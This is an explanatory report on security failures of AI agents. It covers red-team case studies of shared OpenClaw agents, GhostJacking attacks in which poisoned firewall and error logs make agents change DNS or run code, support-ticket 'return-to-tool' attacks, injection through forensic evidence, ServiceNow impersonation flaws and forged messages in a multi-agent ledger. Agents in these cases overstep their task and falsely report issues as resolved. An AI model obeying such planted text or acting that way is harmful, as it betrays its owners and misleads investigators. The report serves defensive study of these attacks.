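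Such statements are still useful as leads. Ash was right about the changed display name, for example, and anyone with the Discord record can confirm it. The evidence should come from a system that the agent does not write to, such as the mail provider or the chat service. The same concern applies to the study's own archive. Shapira reports that Doug and Mira supplied "cleaned-up, redacted versions of their own session logs", with little intervention from Andy. Nothing suggests that they removed anything important, but a company investigating an incident would not want a suspected agent to redact its own logs.

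### Attacks that did not work

In Case Study 15, the researcher Gabriele Sarti emailed Doug and Mira from a personal address, claiming to be Andy. The email warned that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts and asked the agents to stop listening to the impostor. Both agents were right to refuse, but their reasoning was poor. They checked the story by asking Andy on Discord, where he replied "I am still me, your creator", but an impostor in control of the account would have written much the same.

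The agents also treated their agreement as extra evidence, and one remarked "good redundancy". Both relied on the same Discord account, so the second opinion added almost nothing. An audit trail that recorded only "owner confirmed identity" would hide this weakness. It would need to name the channel used for the confirmation so that readers could see it was the one in dispute.

Sarti offered other proof, including photographs and personal knowledge, and Doug replied that these were "authentication methods you control". This caution was sensible, but it would also have shut out the real Andy if a thief had taken the accounts. Meta has the same problem with users who have lost their old mailboxes. To avoid this, the owner and the agent would have to agree in advance on a second way to make contact.

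Case Study 16 began when Shapira asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Andy later reminded both to check their email, and they posted summaries of their recent work in a joint channel. Doug read Mira's and warned that Shapira was "running the same pattern on both of us". Mira agreed and promised to stop, but as far as the researchers could tell, it did not save the new rule in its memory files. Each request looked minor in isolation, and the pattern became visible only when somebody compared the two conversations.

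Ash also rejected more than fourteen variations on fake system commands and official-looking tags, some hidden in images or encoded text. It was better at spotting messages that looked like attacks than at noticing that a polite, hurried colleague wasn't entitled to the emails he wanted.

### Responsibility

Shapira and colleagues ask who is at fault for the lost mail setup in Case Study 1. They consider the visitor who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who let the agent run any command, and the company that trained the model, but they do not choose between them. They mention two legal claims that could be brought against the companies that develop such applications: product liability for a defective design, and unjust enrichment, under which a court can make a company give up profits it gained unfairly at others' expense.

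Who is responsible probably depends on the kind of failure. When an agent does too much for a known visitor, whoever deployed it seems to bear much of the responsibility, because only that person could say what visitors were entitled to. When an agent accepts an impostor as its owner, the software's developers bear more responsibility, because they could have the software compare IDs, a check few owners would think to set up. In both cases the visitor chose to mislead the agent and would ordinarily deserve the most blame. Here the visitors were colleagues with permission to attack, and the main loss was Chris's time.

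### How far the results carry

The study shows that these failures can happen but not how often, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. They aimed to find vulnerabilities, for which one example is enough, and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. Doug and Mira gave opposite answers to the same request although they shared an owner and a model, which suggests that any single result might have been different.

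Case Study 10 shows that a persistent attacker can overcome an agent's refusals. A researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution", a shared document that the researcher could keep editing, and later added harmful instructions to it. In the summary of their February version, Shapira and colleagues wrote that Ash complied. The later version says that Ash complied roughly half the time, and that the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal until it did. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within three attempts 87.5% of the time and within five about 97% of the time. The real odds may have been higher, because the refusals helped the researcher improve the wording.

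The setup is a more serious limitation. Under OpenClaw's security recommendations, its agents are not meant for several users, and untrusted people should have no direct access to channels such as Discord. The researchers gave twenty people that access and removed restrictions on tools. They acknowledge this in the later version of the paper and call the result a "homebrewed" system, but the February version's description of the setup omits this point. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often a carefully configured OpenClaw agent would obey a stranger.

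It remains relevant to owners who share an agent, as some evidently do. An OpenClaw release note warns people who run several agents on one gateway, the program that connects agents to their channels, that the default settings now let some agents read other users' transcripts. It tells users who do not trust each other to keep separate gateways. Even an owner who follows all this advice will usually want the agent to read email, and anyone who knows the address can email it.

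Automated tests could supply the missing rates, because software can repeat an attack hundreds of times. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tests OpenClaw-type agents this way and cites ClawsBench, which evaluates the safety of office assistants in simulated workspaces. To find out whether newer models behave better in Ash's position, researchers would have to repeat Case Studies 2 and 8 with the same files and permissions, changing only the model. A better model might well refuse to give Jannali the other emails. But in a new channel, without Chris's ID or some other proof, it would still have to guess who was writing or refuse everyone, including Chris.

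## Agents that took orders from the logs and databases they were reading

The visitors who misled Ash sent it messages, but an attacker can also mislead an agent without contacting it, by leaving text in a record the agent will read later, such as a firewall log or a support ticket. Two companies that sell security products, Tenet and Trend Micro, described such attacks in 2026. Both gain from alarm about agents, so their estimates of the danger need more caution than their descriptions of how the attacks work.

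### A blocked request that changed a company's DNS

On 9 August 2026, researchers from Tenet Security, which makes software meant to predict and stop risky agent actions, presented an attack they call GhostJacking at the DEF CON hacking conference. The attacker sends a website a request that contains instructions for an AI agent. Cloudflare's firewall blocks the request and, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, logs it word for word. Later, an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked request. The agent reads the instructions, changes the company's DNS settings and reports the issue as resolved. Browsers and mail servers use DNS to find the machine behind a domain name, so the change can send the company's visitors and email to the attacker.

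According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the attacker's text in the demonstration imitated a security scanner's output and included a "finding" about DNS for the agent to fix. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and had separate connections for reading Cloudflare's data and for changing settings. The attacker didn't need an account with the company and only had to send a request that the firewall would block.

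Tenet also attacked agents connected to Datadog and Sentry, two services that collect error reports from software. Both use keys that let a web page submit reports, and anyone who finds a key in the page's code can submit a false report. Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed Datadog keys and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. In the Sentry attack, Sentry's own agent, Seer, read the false report and presented the attacker's proposed fix as its own conclusion. A second agent, Cursor, acted on that conclusion and ran the attacker's code. An investigator who traced Cursor's instruction back one step would find Seer, a legitimate part of the company's software, and might stop there.

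### Nine in ten, and 48 organisations

Tenet reported that the Cloudflare attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 model. The live demonstration used a different agent, Cursor. The press reports do not give the number of trials. If Tenet ran only ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. Even 55% would be serious, because the attacker can send more requests, and each one the firewall blocks adds another copy of the instructions to the log.

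The number of exposed organisations is less certain. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 with a "potentially susceptible" setup, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies. *The firewall blocked the attack* (Churchill, 2026) states this more strongly, as 48 with "the exact exposed setup". Forkast, a news site, gives an estimate of more than 15,000 organisations, and Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* calls half of the Fortune 500 vulnerable. That claim seems to be based on how many of those companies use Cloudflare (42%) or Datadog (48%). But a Cloudflare customer is open to the DNS attack only if it has also given an agent access to the firewall log and permission to change DNS records. The 48 is the most useful of these figures because it gives a minimum for how many organisations may have done so. None of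 the reports names a company that lost its domain this way.

### Support tickets and permitted tools

Unlike a blocked request, a support ticket carries no label marking it as suspect. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, an article for Trend Micro, Park imagines a company whose agent sorts support tickets and can query the company's database. An attacker files a ticket containing instructions. The agent reads it, fetches authentication tokens from the database and posts them in a public comment thread, using only its own account and approved tools.

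Park calls this "return-to-tool", a kind of indirect prompt injection in which the planted instruction makes an agent "call its authorized tools against the principal it serves". The name echoes return-oriented programming, an older technique in which an attacker strings together fragments of code already present in a program. Park's version uses the agent's tools instead of code fragments. In another of Park's scenarios, a ticket leads the agent to carry out a ransomware attack without any malicious program. The agent encrypts every customer's email address with the database's own encryption function and a key that only the attacker holds.

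Park explains why the usual defences miss the attack. The attack is written in plain prose, with no malicious code for a firewall to detect. Isolating the agent and the database from the outside world does not help, because the attack takes place between the two. Park also argues that role permissions control which tables an agent may use but not which rows. This last argument is weak for the stolen tokens, because Park puts them in a "secrets table", which a ticket-sorting agent has no obvious need to read. The theft would have failed if the company had denied the agent access to that table. The argument is stronger for the ransomware, because a support agent may well need to update customers' details.

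Park insists that the scenario "is not hypothetical", but the evidence shows exposure to attack rather than actual attacks. A vulnerable database connector had more than 100,000 downloads from Docker Hub, a library of packaged software. That count doesn't measure victims, and it can include many downloads of the same package by one automated system. The connector was labelled "read-only", but a flaw that had been public for more than a year let a crafted query get around the restriction. Docker Hub stopped offering the connector shortly after Trend Micro reported the flaw in January 2026. An investigator who trusted the label would rule out the agent as the source of an altered record.

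Trend Micro also tested an attack hidden in a passport image on 13 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The attack fully or partially succeeded against nearly every vendor, which shows that the weakness is common among leading models, but Park's article does not give the attack's success rate against each model.

### Four entries and a missing link

The two attacks would leave records roughly like these.

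| Stage | Firewall attack | Support-ticket attack |
|---|---|---|
| Text arrives | Outside request: blocked | Customer's ticket: accepted |
| Agent reads it | Agent's account read the blocked request | Agent's account read the ticket |
| Agent acts | Agent's account changed DNS records: permitted | Agent's account read tokens and posted a comment: permitted |
| Afterwards | Agent's report: issue resolved | No alert |

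The first three entries in each column are accurate. The firewall blocked the request, the analyst wanted the agent to read it, and the agent's account had permission to change DNS records. Tenet calls such a sequence the "Authorized Intent Chain", which zerberos blog's *triage agentjacking* discusses. The only false entry is the agent's report that it had resolved the issue, and an agent would write the same report after a real repair.

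The audit trail doesn't show which text prompted the agent's action. Investigators can't infer this from the order of events, because companies use these agents to read about faults and then fix them. A DNS change a few seconds after the agent read the firewall log would look like a successful repair. An investigator who relied on the account field might even blame the analyst, who had only asked the agent to review a blocked request.

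As in Ortiz's case, a stored copy of the model's full input could restore the link, provided it showed the source of each passage. If the new DNS address appeared only in a request that the firewall had refused, an attack would almost certainly be the explanation, since a long, arbitrary address is unlikely to match by coincidence. The ticket attack might leave no such match, because a ticket could ask for tokens in general terms. The investigator would then have to argue from the meaning of the text.

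Word-for-word logging helps the investigator here. The supplier in Ortiz's case could change its web page after the theft, but the firewall's copy of the attacker's request lasts as long as the company keeps the log. A company that stripped the text of blocked requests to protect its agents would also destroy its best evidence. It could instead keep the full text in a separate store that the agents cannot read and show them only details extracted by ordinary software, such as the time, the page requested and the rule that blocked the request.

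The victim's log may not show an attacker's failed attempts. David C expected attackers to need several tries, which would leave refusals in the log. In a laboratory, Tenet had one AI agent devise an attack on another, and each refusal by the target revealed wording it would accept. If an attacker practises on a private copy of the victim's agent, those refusals are recorded only on the attacker's own machine.

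### When the investigator's own tool reads the evidence

A company that finds its DNS records altered may well ask a language model to search the logs for the cause. The model will read the same blocked request, which still contains the attacker's instructions. It might carry them out again, or treat the attacker's claim that the change fixed a fault as true.

Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, examine this problem in criminal investigations, where the suspect controlled the contents of a seized device and the examiner has to read them. They sort what a suspect can do to evidence into five techniques:

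- **Destruction** removes the evidence before anyone examines it.
- **Hiding** keeps a reader from finding it.
- **Obstruction** prevents complete processing, for example by exceeding the amount of text a model can take in.
- **Modification** plants or alters content so that a reader believes something false.
- **Injection** plants content that acts on the reader, such as an instruction that a model obeys.

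Only injection is new with language models, and even it resembles older attacks on forensic software. The classification depends on who reads the text. A human examiner would treat "this file has been verified irrelevant" as a claim to check, while a model might treat it as an order to skip the file.

Human examiners, ordinary software and models also perceive different things, which Breitinger and colleagues call a perception gap. An examiner who opens a document cannot see white text on a white page, but a model that receives the extracted text can read it. Conversely, a model that handles only text misses words inside a picture that the examiner can read. Human review is therefore weakest against the instructions most useful to an attacker, those that the model can read and the examiner cannot see.

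In the three demonstrations, the researchers put unconcealed plain-text notes on disk images. They examined the disk images with Autopsy, a forensic program, connected to gemma-4-12b, a small model running on the examiner's computer. In the first demonstration, a disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note that described them as photographs of triceratopses. When the examiner asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos, the model said no and cited the note. It could not check the photographs because the connection to Autopsy returned every file as text.

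In the second, the attacker wrote a note instructing the agent to leave a warning on the examiner's computer that the disk image was corrupt and its data unreliable. The attacker could not have known which folders the agent could write to, but the model searched for one and saved the file there. The computer's records would attribute that file to the examiner's own software. A defence lawyer who found it could reasonably ask why the examiner's computer had a warning that the prosecution's evidence was unreliable, and the examiner might struggle to answer without the model's transcript.

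The third note told the agent to contact a web address before reporting its results, a request that could alert a suspect that somebody was examining the device. The model wrote in its reasoning that the note might be an attack, but it contacted the address anyway. An investigator who later found that reasoning would have good evidence of where the instruction came from.

Each of these results comes from a single run. In wider testing, all three attacks also succeeded on a larger Gemma model, and some succeeded on three other models. Often the model never found the note, and larger models were misled less often. Breitinger and colleagues suggest that an attack succeeds only if the model is capable enough to find the note but not to recognise the deception. They did not test the large commercial models, so little can be inferred from their results about how often a well-equipped police laboratory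 would be misled. They point out that a commercial forensic product gives every customer the same prompts, so a suspect could buy the product and study them in advance.

### Treating log text as data

One remedy is to tell the model to treat everything in a log as material to analyse, never as an instruction. In a stronger version, the software wraps each piece of outside text in markers. Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Hines and colleagues in which marking cut the share of attacks that succeeded from over 50% to below 2%, though an attacker who learns a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. The Zerberos blog reports that in Tenet's earlier work agents obeyed planted text even when their system prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. Churchill says that attackers will defeat a rule in a prompt "about ninety per cent of the time", but Tenet's nine-in-ten figure does not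 support this, because the reports do not show that the agent in that test had such a rule.

Labeling text as "data" also does not protect an agent from false claims in it. The note about triceratopses would have been misleading even without its instruction, and a detector that looks for instructions would miss a false claim that contains none. However, Breitinger and colleagues mention a study by Thornton in which planted comments saying that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models. A repair agent has a further difficulty because it is supposed to act on what a log reports, such as a broken DNS record.

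Filters at the source are less effective. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry responded to Tenet by blocking the specific text used in Tenet's proof of concept, which an attacker can reword. Callahan's *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (2026) reports that Sentry considered a fix for the root cause "technically not defensible". Sentry's position is reasonable, because its service exists to deliver error reports from software it does not control, and it cannot tell which sentences another company's agent will obey.

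### Proposing without approving

Churchill recommends separating the power to propose a change from the power to approve it. The agent drafts the exact DNS record, and code outside the model determines whether the change may go ahead. Reading logs and restarting a named service can remain automatic, while changes that are hard to reverse, such as DNS or account privilege changes, go to a human. Churchill's company, Workloft, applies this to its own agents, which draft posts for a person to publish. Cloudflare (2026) describes a similar division in its security service, where ordinary software collects the evidence, models analyse it and human analysts receive the recommendations.

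This separation is much stronger than a rule in a prompt, because code enforces it whatever the model outputs. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, share this view and recommend refusing by default anything a company has not expressly allowed. That default would not have stopped the DNS change in Tenet's demonstration, because the company had allowed its agent to change DNS settings. Tenet advises blocking outbound network access by default, which should stop the theft of credentials through Datadog but not the DNS change, because the agent makes that change through a connection to Cloudflare that the company set up.

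The text that misleads an agent can also mislead the person approving its actions. If the request for approval reads "Fix DNS fault found by scanner", the approver sees the attacker's explanation in the agent's words. Approval would then make the audit trail more misleading, because it would show that a named employee had authorised the attack. Approvers also get tired. LM Studio, the program that ran the model in the forensic tests, asks for permission before each tool call by default, but users can allow all calls with one click. Breitinger and colleagues consider this a weak safeguard.

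The approver needs to see where a proposed change came from as well as the change itself. A notice that read "This change is based on text from a request that the firewall blocked" would make most people stop. Code can also do some of the checking, much as Quarkslab's repaired medical tool did, by comparing the proposed address with a list of servers the company owns and refusing any address not on it. The list has to be stored where the agent cannot edit it, and somebody has to keep it current.

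Requiring approval for an agent's changes gives no protection when the agent's output is a conclusion. The model that denied there were any rhinos, gemma-4-12b, had read-only access, so it made no change to approve. When Breitinger and colleagues gave it a tool for viewing the photographs, it corrected its answer and reported that the note contradicted them. The same tool did not correct the other model they tried.

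## ServiceNow agents that acted under another employee's name

An investigator of Tenet's DNS attack might have blamed the analyst who asked the agent to review the firewall log. The risk of blaming the wrong person is greater on ServiceNow, a platform companies use for internal requests such as IT faults and new equipment, because its AI agents normally work under the account of whoever starts them. In 2025, Aaron Costello, who then led research at the security firm AppOmni, found two ways attackers could exploit this. In one, an employee with few rights left an instruction in a support ticket, and an administrator's agent carried it out with the administrator's rights. In the other, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher, an outsider who knew only an employee's email address could start agents as that employee.

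### Borrowed rights and borrowed names

ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* describes two identities that an agent can run under. By default, it runs as a "dynamic user", with the identity and roles (sets of permissions) of the person who starts it. A company can instead create an "AI user", a separate account with fixed roles. The default keeps junior employees from using an agent to open records they couldn't open directly. But if an administrator starts the same agent, it gets the administrator's rights.

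The choice also determines whose name goes in the audit trail. Dmytriiev, Shyshkova and Eggenschwiler, in a published exchange between ServiceNow and telecommunications operators, write that the platform ties every agent action to either "the delegating user's identity" or the AI user. According to ServiceNow's *Viewing Sys Audit and Audit Relationship Change tables*, each entry in the main audit table gives the table, field and record that changed, the user who made the change, and the old and new values. An entry therefore identifies an account but has no field for the source of the instruction. The table covers only new and changed records, so an agent that only reads a record leaves no entry in it.

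### A ticket with an administrator's rights

AppOmni describes the ticket attack as "second-order" prompt injection, a form of indirect injection in which the attacker's text sits in a record until a colleague's agent reads it. For the test, Costello created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. This user filed a ticket whose description contained an instruction for any agent reading it to copy in the text of a confidential ticket. An administrator then started an agent to categorise the new ticket.

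That agent's job was to read and summarise tickets, but when a ServiceNow agent can't finish a task alone, a component called the Orchestrator looks for another agent in the same team that can help. Agents that a company deploys to the same chat channel join one team by default, often without the company realising it. Here the Orchestrator found an agent that could change records. Both agents had the administrator's rights, which made them confused deputies. The confidential text appeared in the attacker's own ticket, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello had agents give the attacker the administrator role and email data out of the company.

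If the company audits its tickets, ServiceNow's description of the audit table implies an entry roughly like this one for the copied text.

| Audit field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Table | Incident |
| Field | Description |
| Record | The attacker's ticket |
| User | The administrator |
| Old value | The attacker's instruction |
| New value | The text of the confidential ticket |

An investigator who read only the user and the new value would conclude that the administrator had leaked a confidential ticket to a colleague. The old value is evidence against this, because it contains the instruction that the agent had to overwrite to deliver the stolen text. The attacker would leave less evidence by asking for the administrator role, because the change would then be in a different record from the instruction. That entry would show an administrator promoting a colleague, with nothing to link it to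 the ticket, and the two might look like accomplices.

ServiceNow keeps other records that could connect the ticket to the change. It lists separate tables for an agent's tasks, the tools the agent ran and the messages it exchanged with people, and ServiceNow's *Generative AI Controller tables* describes a log with a field for the prompt. AppOmni recommends comparing the original task with the tools the agents used. That would work well here, since a request to categorise a ticket gives an agent no reason to rewrite the ticket's description or promote its author. But an investigator has to think to check these records, and the platform's own alerts may not help, because the list of access problems described in ServiceNow's *Security & Privacy tab in AI Control Tower* gives the user ID of whoever ran the agent.

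Customers have not always seen the name the documentation implies. In *Now Assist AI Agent updates to Incident shows AI did it* (2026), a post on ServiceNow's forum, a customer complained that the activity log credited updates to "AI" instead of the person who had requested them. Someone replied that this was correct because the agents write under a system identity. In *Why Are AI‑Generated Work Notes Showing Null as the User?* (2026), a customer whose agent ran as a dynamic user reported that the name had changed from "AI" to "null". Both posts concern what users see on a ticket, which may differ from the audit table. Crediting "AI" would keep suspicion off the administrator but hide who started the agent. A delegation token that names both the user and the agent would still omit the person who wrote the ticket.

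### BodySnatcher

Companies can connect ServiceNow's chatbot to services such as Slack, so that employees can make requests without logging in to ServiceNow. The connection depends on two checks. The outside service presents a secret to prove that it is an approved service, and ServiceNow then links the person using it to an employee's account.

AppOmni found that both checks were weak in a set of connections ServiceNow had added for outside AI agents. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer, so anyone who learned it could use it against any company where the connections were active. The connections required only an employee's email address, with no second factor, to link a person to that employee's account. ServiceNow then processed the rest of the conversation under that employee's identity. A company's own login rules made no difference, because the attacker never went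 through the login page.

AppOmni considered the risk from this alone "relatively minimal". An outsider could send support staff misleading messages in an employee's name, but could not see the replies. Costello then found that an outsider could use the same route to start any active agent that the impersonated employee had permission to use, including agents the company had not deployed to any channel. One agent that ServiceNow supplied to all its customers could create records in any table. Posing as an administrator, Costello had this agent create an account and give it the administrator role. Costello then reset the password and logged in.

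The agent asked for confirmation before each of the two changes. Costello couldn't see the questions but sent approval anyway, and the agent accepted it as the administrator's.

The audit entries for the new account and its role would therefore carry the administrator's name, if the company audits those tables. After BodySnatcher, the stored conversation would look even worse for the administrator, because it would contain the attacker's request and two approvals, all under the administrator's name. An investigator could reasonably conclude that the administrator had created a secret account and twice confirmed the decision. In the ticket attack, by contrast, the conversation would contain the harmless request that the administrator really made.

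### Severity, fix and evidence of use

ServiceNow rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, on version 4.0 of the standard severity scale, according to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) lists 9.8 on an older version of the scale. ServiceNow classified the weakness as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which describes the agent that could write to any table but not the email check that let the impostor in.

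AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. On 30 October, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts. It also supplied updates for customers who run their own. The public entry followed on 12 January 2026. The ticket attack has no fix date because ServiceNow did not treat it as a flaw.

ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone exploited BodySnatcher before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 14 January, that lists exploitation as "none". These statements are reassuring, but less so than for an ordinary break-in, because a successful attacker would have left log entries in a real employee's name, and a search for actions by unknown users could miss the first steps.

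ServiceNow's records of the tools that agents ran expire after 13 months, so a company that wants to check for itself may have already lost some of the evidence. On that schedule, the last records from before the October 2025 fix expired at the end of November 2026, unless the company had exported them.

Nobody appears to have reported the ticket attack outside a test either, so no employee is known to have been wrongly blamed because of either attack. AppOmni called BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date", but it had a commercial reason to stress the danger, having launched a product to protect ServiceNow's agents two months before the flaw became public (AppOmni, 2025). The firm also says nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use the two affected applications, but that doesn't show how many of them were open to the attack.

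### Clearing the administrator

The two attacks put the same innocent person under suspicion, but the evidence in that person's favour is different.

| | Ticket attack | BodySnatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An employee with few rights | An outsider |
| What the administrator did | Started an agent for another purpose | Nothing |
| Name on the change | The administrator's, by default | The administrator's |
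| Stored conversation | The administrator's real request | The attacker's words under the administrator's name |
| Best evidence for the administrator | An instruction in a ticket that somebody else wrote | No matching request in the outside service's own records |
| Would stronger authentication help? | No | Yes |
| Who answers a request for confirmation? | The administrator | The attacker |

After the ticket attack, the administrator would have to admit starting the agent and then show that the harmful instruction came from elsewhere. The ticket's text, author and filing time should be enough to show this if the company has kept them.

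After BodySnatcher, the administrator would have to prove that they had not used the chatbot at all. The absence of a ServiceNow login at that time is weak evidence, because people who use the chatbot through another service don't need to log in. The other service's records would be better evidence, because a genuine request should appear in them, whereas the attacker contacted ServiceNow directly. ServiceNow's table of the entry points from which people and systems can start an agent might also show that the request came through a connection the administrator never used. Finally, somebody had to log in to the new account, and that login may be traceable to the attacker.

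Both findings could also help a guilty employee. An administrator who had created a secret account could blame BodySnatcher. That excuse is weak for anything done after the company installed the fix, and the other service's records could contradict it for anything done earlier. The ticket attack has no such cut-off date, so an investigator who hears "the agent did it" has to check whether any text the agent read, such as a ticket, contained the instruction, and the excuse fails if none did.

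### Why a better login cures only one

In BodySnatcher, authentication misidentified the user. AppOmni says that a second factor at the linking stage would have stopped the attack before it reached an agent. AppOmni reports that ServiceNow's immediate response was to replace the shared secret and remove the powerful agent. It advises customers to require a second factor on connections they have built themselves, and warns that changing the setting works only if the linking script performs the check. ServiceNow's *Record management AI agent*, a page from August 2026, describes an agent with the same name as the one ServiceNow removed. This agent is closed to outside agents by default and changes records only after the user approves. It may be a restricted version of the old agent or a replacement.

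In the ticket attack, authentication correctly identified both users. The attacker filed the ticket under their own account, and the administrator was properly logged in, so a stricter login would not have stopped the attack. The error came afterwards, when the agents used the administrator's rights to carry out the attacker's instruction.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation instead of changing the product. Costello agreed up to a point, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default settings. ServiceNow designed its agents to recruit one another and to use the rights of whoever starts them, but that doesn't make the outcome acceptable, since no company wants someone who writes a ticket to direct an administrator's agent. The defaults were only part of the cause.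 According to AppOmni, the attack works only if the agents' tools can run without approval, and in the later BodySnatcher test the tool for creating records was set to require approval.

AppOmni therefore recommends supervised mode, in which a person approves each action, for any tool that changes records or sends email. In an article on ServiceNow's site, Chen gives similar advice for sensitive or critical actions. Supervision helps against the ticket attack because the real administrator receives the approval request and may wonder why categorising a ticket involves copying another one. It did not stop BodySnatcher, because the attacker answered the approval request in the administrator's place.

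AppOmni also recommends putting agents into separate teams, so that one that reads tickets can't recruit one that grants roles. ServiceNow's newer systems block everyone from starting an agent by default, until the company names who may do so. That rule would not have stopped either attack, because the administrator in the first was allowed to start the agent, and the impostor in the second passed as someone who was.

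ServiceNow limits borrowed rights mainly through role masking. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*, an agent then runs with only the roles that the user holds and that are also on a list approved for that agent. If an administrator holds roles A, B and C and the list contains B and D, the agent gets B. If the list is short enough, an attacker could no longer use a ticket to obtain the administrator role. The copying would be harder to prevent, because an agent that works on tickets needs a role that lets it read and update them, and that role may well cover the confidential ticket too.

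Masking still takes no account of the access rights of the person who wrote the text. David C proposes that a model should drop to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is reading. This would be easier to apply here than in Ortiz's case, because ServiceNow records who filed each ticket. Software could let the agent categorise the ticket with the administrator's rights but open other records only if the ticket's author could open them. Costello's low-privileged user could not read the confidential ticket, so the copying would have failed. The drawback is that the agent could no longer consult similar tickets from other employees, which is often how support staff solve a new one.

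## A multi-agent ledger that recorded forged messages as genuine

In the BodySnatcher attack, ServiceNow accepted an employee's email address as proof of identity. Connexin, an experimental system for running teams of AI agents in clinical research, at first required no proof. Each agent put a sender's name on its own messages, and the system copied that name into its audit trail. *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, by Connexin's developers Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026), reports tests of what one hostile agent could do as a result.

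In a team of clinical research agents, one might decide which patients belong in a study, another might check the dosing rules, and a third might review the result. Any of them may handle patient data, and an error by one can affect a medical conclusion, so the hospital needs to know which agent produced each output.

The tested version had two agents, a worker and a reviewer. Each ran in its own container (an isolated software environment) on its own network, and a gateway handled requests from outside. All messages between them had to pass through a relay, the only component connected to more than one network. For each message, the relay looked up whether the named sender could send that type of message to that recipient. It put permitted messages in the recipient's mailbox, rejected the rest and recorded every decision in a ledger. The agents checked their mailboxes every half second and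 acknowledged each message they processed.

Connexin had passed all of its developers' checks, which tested whether it worked as intended but not what happened when an agent turned hostile.

### Twelve attacks by one agent

Alzahrani and Alaskar derived four requirements from guidance on health governance and record-keeping. Containment means each agent stays within its role and communicates with the others only through the relay. Attribution means an investigator can trace every action to the agent that took it. Non-interference means no agent can read or alter another's work. Protected oversight means agents can't read the ledger and data leaves only by approved routes.

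The attacker controlled the worker's code, as might happen after a prompt injection, but had little access beyond the worker's own. The researchers ran twelve attacks 100 times each and counted an attempt as successful only if the attacker achieved the attack's goal, such as reading someone else's message.

| Requirement | What the worker attempted | Successes, original relay | Successes, repaired relay |
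|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Connect directly to the reviewer or the gateway; send a message by a forbidden route, of a forbidden type or to a non-existent agent | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Attribution | Impersonate the reviewer; resend an earlier valid message | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Attribution | Send a message without a credential | Not applicable | 0 of 100 |
| Non-interference | Read the gateway's mailbox; acknowledge its messages | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
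| Protected oversight | Read the ledger; connect to the internet | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

The original relay faced 1,100 attempts, none of which involved omitting credentials, because the relay used none. It blocked all 500 attempts to break containment and none of the other 600. The useful finding is that six different attacks worked. Repeating each attack added little, since a fixed script run against the same software will usually get the same result each time.

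### What the ledger recorded

| What the worker did | Original ledger | Repaired ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a message as the reviewer | A normal message from the reviewer | A refusal, with the worker's authenticated identity |
| Read the gateway's mailbox | No entry | A refusal, with the worker's authenticated identity |
| Acknowledged the gateway's messages | A normal acknowledgement, with no name | A refusal, with the worker's authenticated identity |

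All 100 forged messages appear in the original ledger under the reviewer's name. A hospital investigating one of them would have examined the reviewer's model, prompt and data and left the worker in service.

The false acknowledgements are subtler. When the worker acknowledged a message meant for the gateway, the relay treated the message as handled and the gateway never processed it. If the message had warned about a dose, an investigator would have seen an ordinary acknowledgement and presumably concluded that the gateway had received the warning and ignored it. The worker could also read the ledger, so an attacker could check how convincing the forgeries looked.

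### Asserted and verified identity

An asserted identity is the name a sender gives, while a verified identity is one the receiving system has checked against something only the rightful holder should have, such as a secret token. Connexin's original ledger stored asserted names in a field that most readers would assume held verified ones. If the developers had labelled that field "claimed sender", the forged entries would have been accurate, but nobody could have used them to tell who sent the messages.

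The repair had five parts and took about 80 lines of code:

1. Each agent receives its own secret token, and only the relay knows which token belongs to which agent. The relay rejects any message whose named sender does not match the token.
2. Each request carries the time and a number that the sender uses only once. The relay rejects requests outside a 30-second window and any number it has already seen in that window, so an attacker cannot resend a copied message.
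3. Only a mailbox's authenticated owner can read it or acknowledge its messages.
4. Only the gateway's credential gives access to the ledger.
5. The networks have no route to the internet.

The relay also logs every refusal with both the claimed and the authenticated identity. If an entry lists "reviewer" as the claimed sender and "worker" as the authenticated one, that is good evidence that the worker tried to pass as the reviewer. Similarly, comparing IDs would have exposed the visitor who took the name "Chris" to fool Ash.

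The repaired relay blocked all 1,200 attempts. The original relay had already blocked 500 of the same kind, so the improvement is in the 600 that had previously succeeded and the 100 made without a credential.

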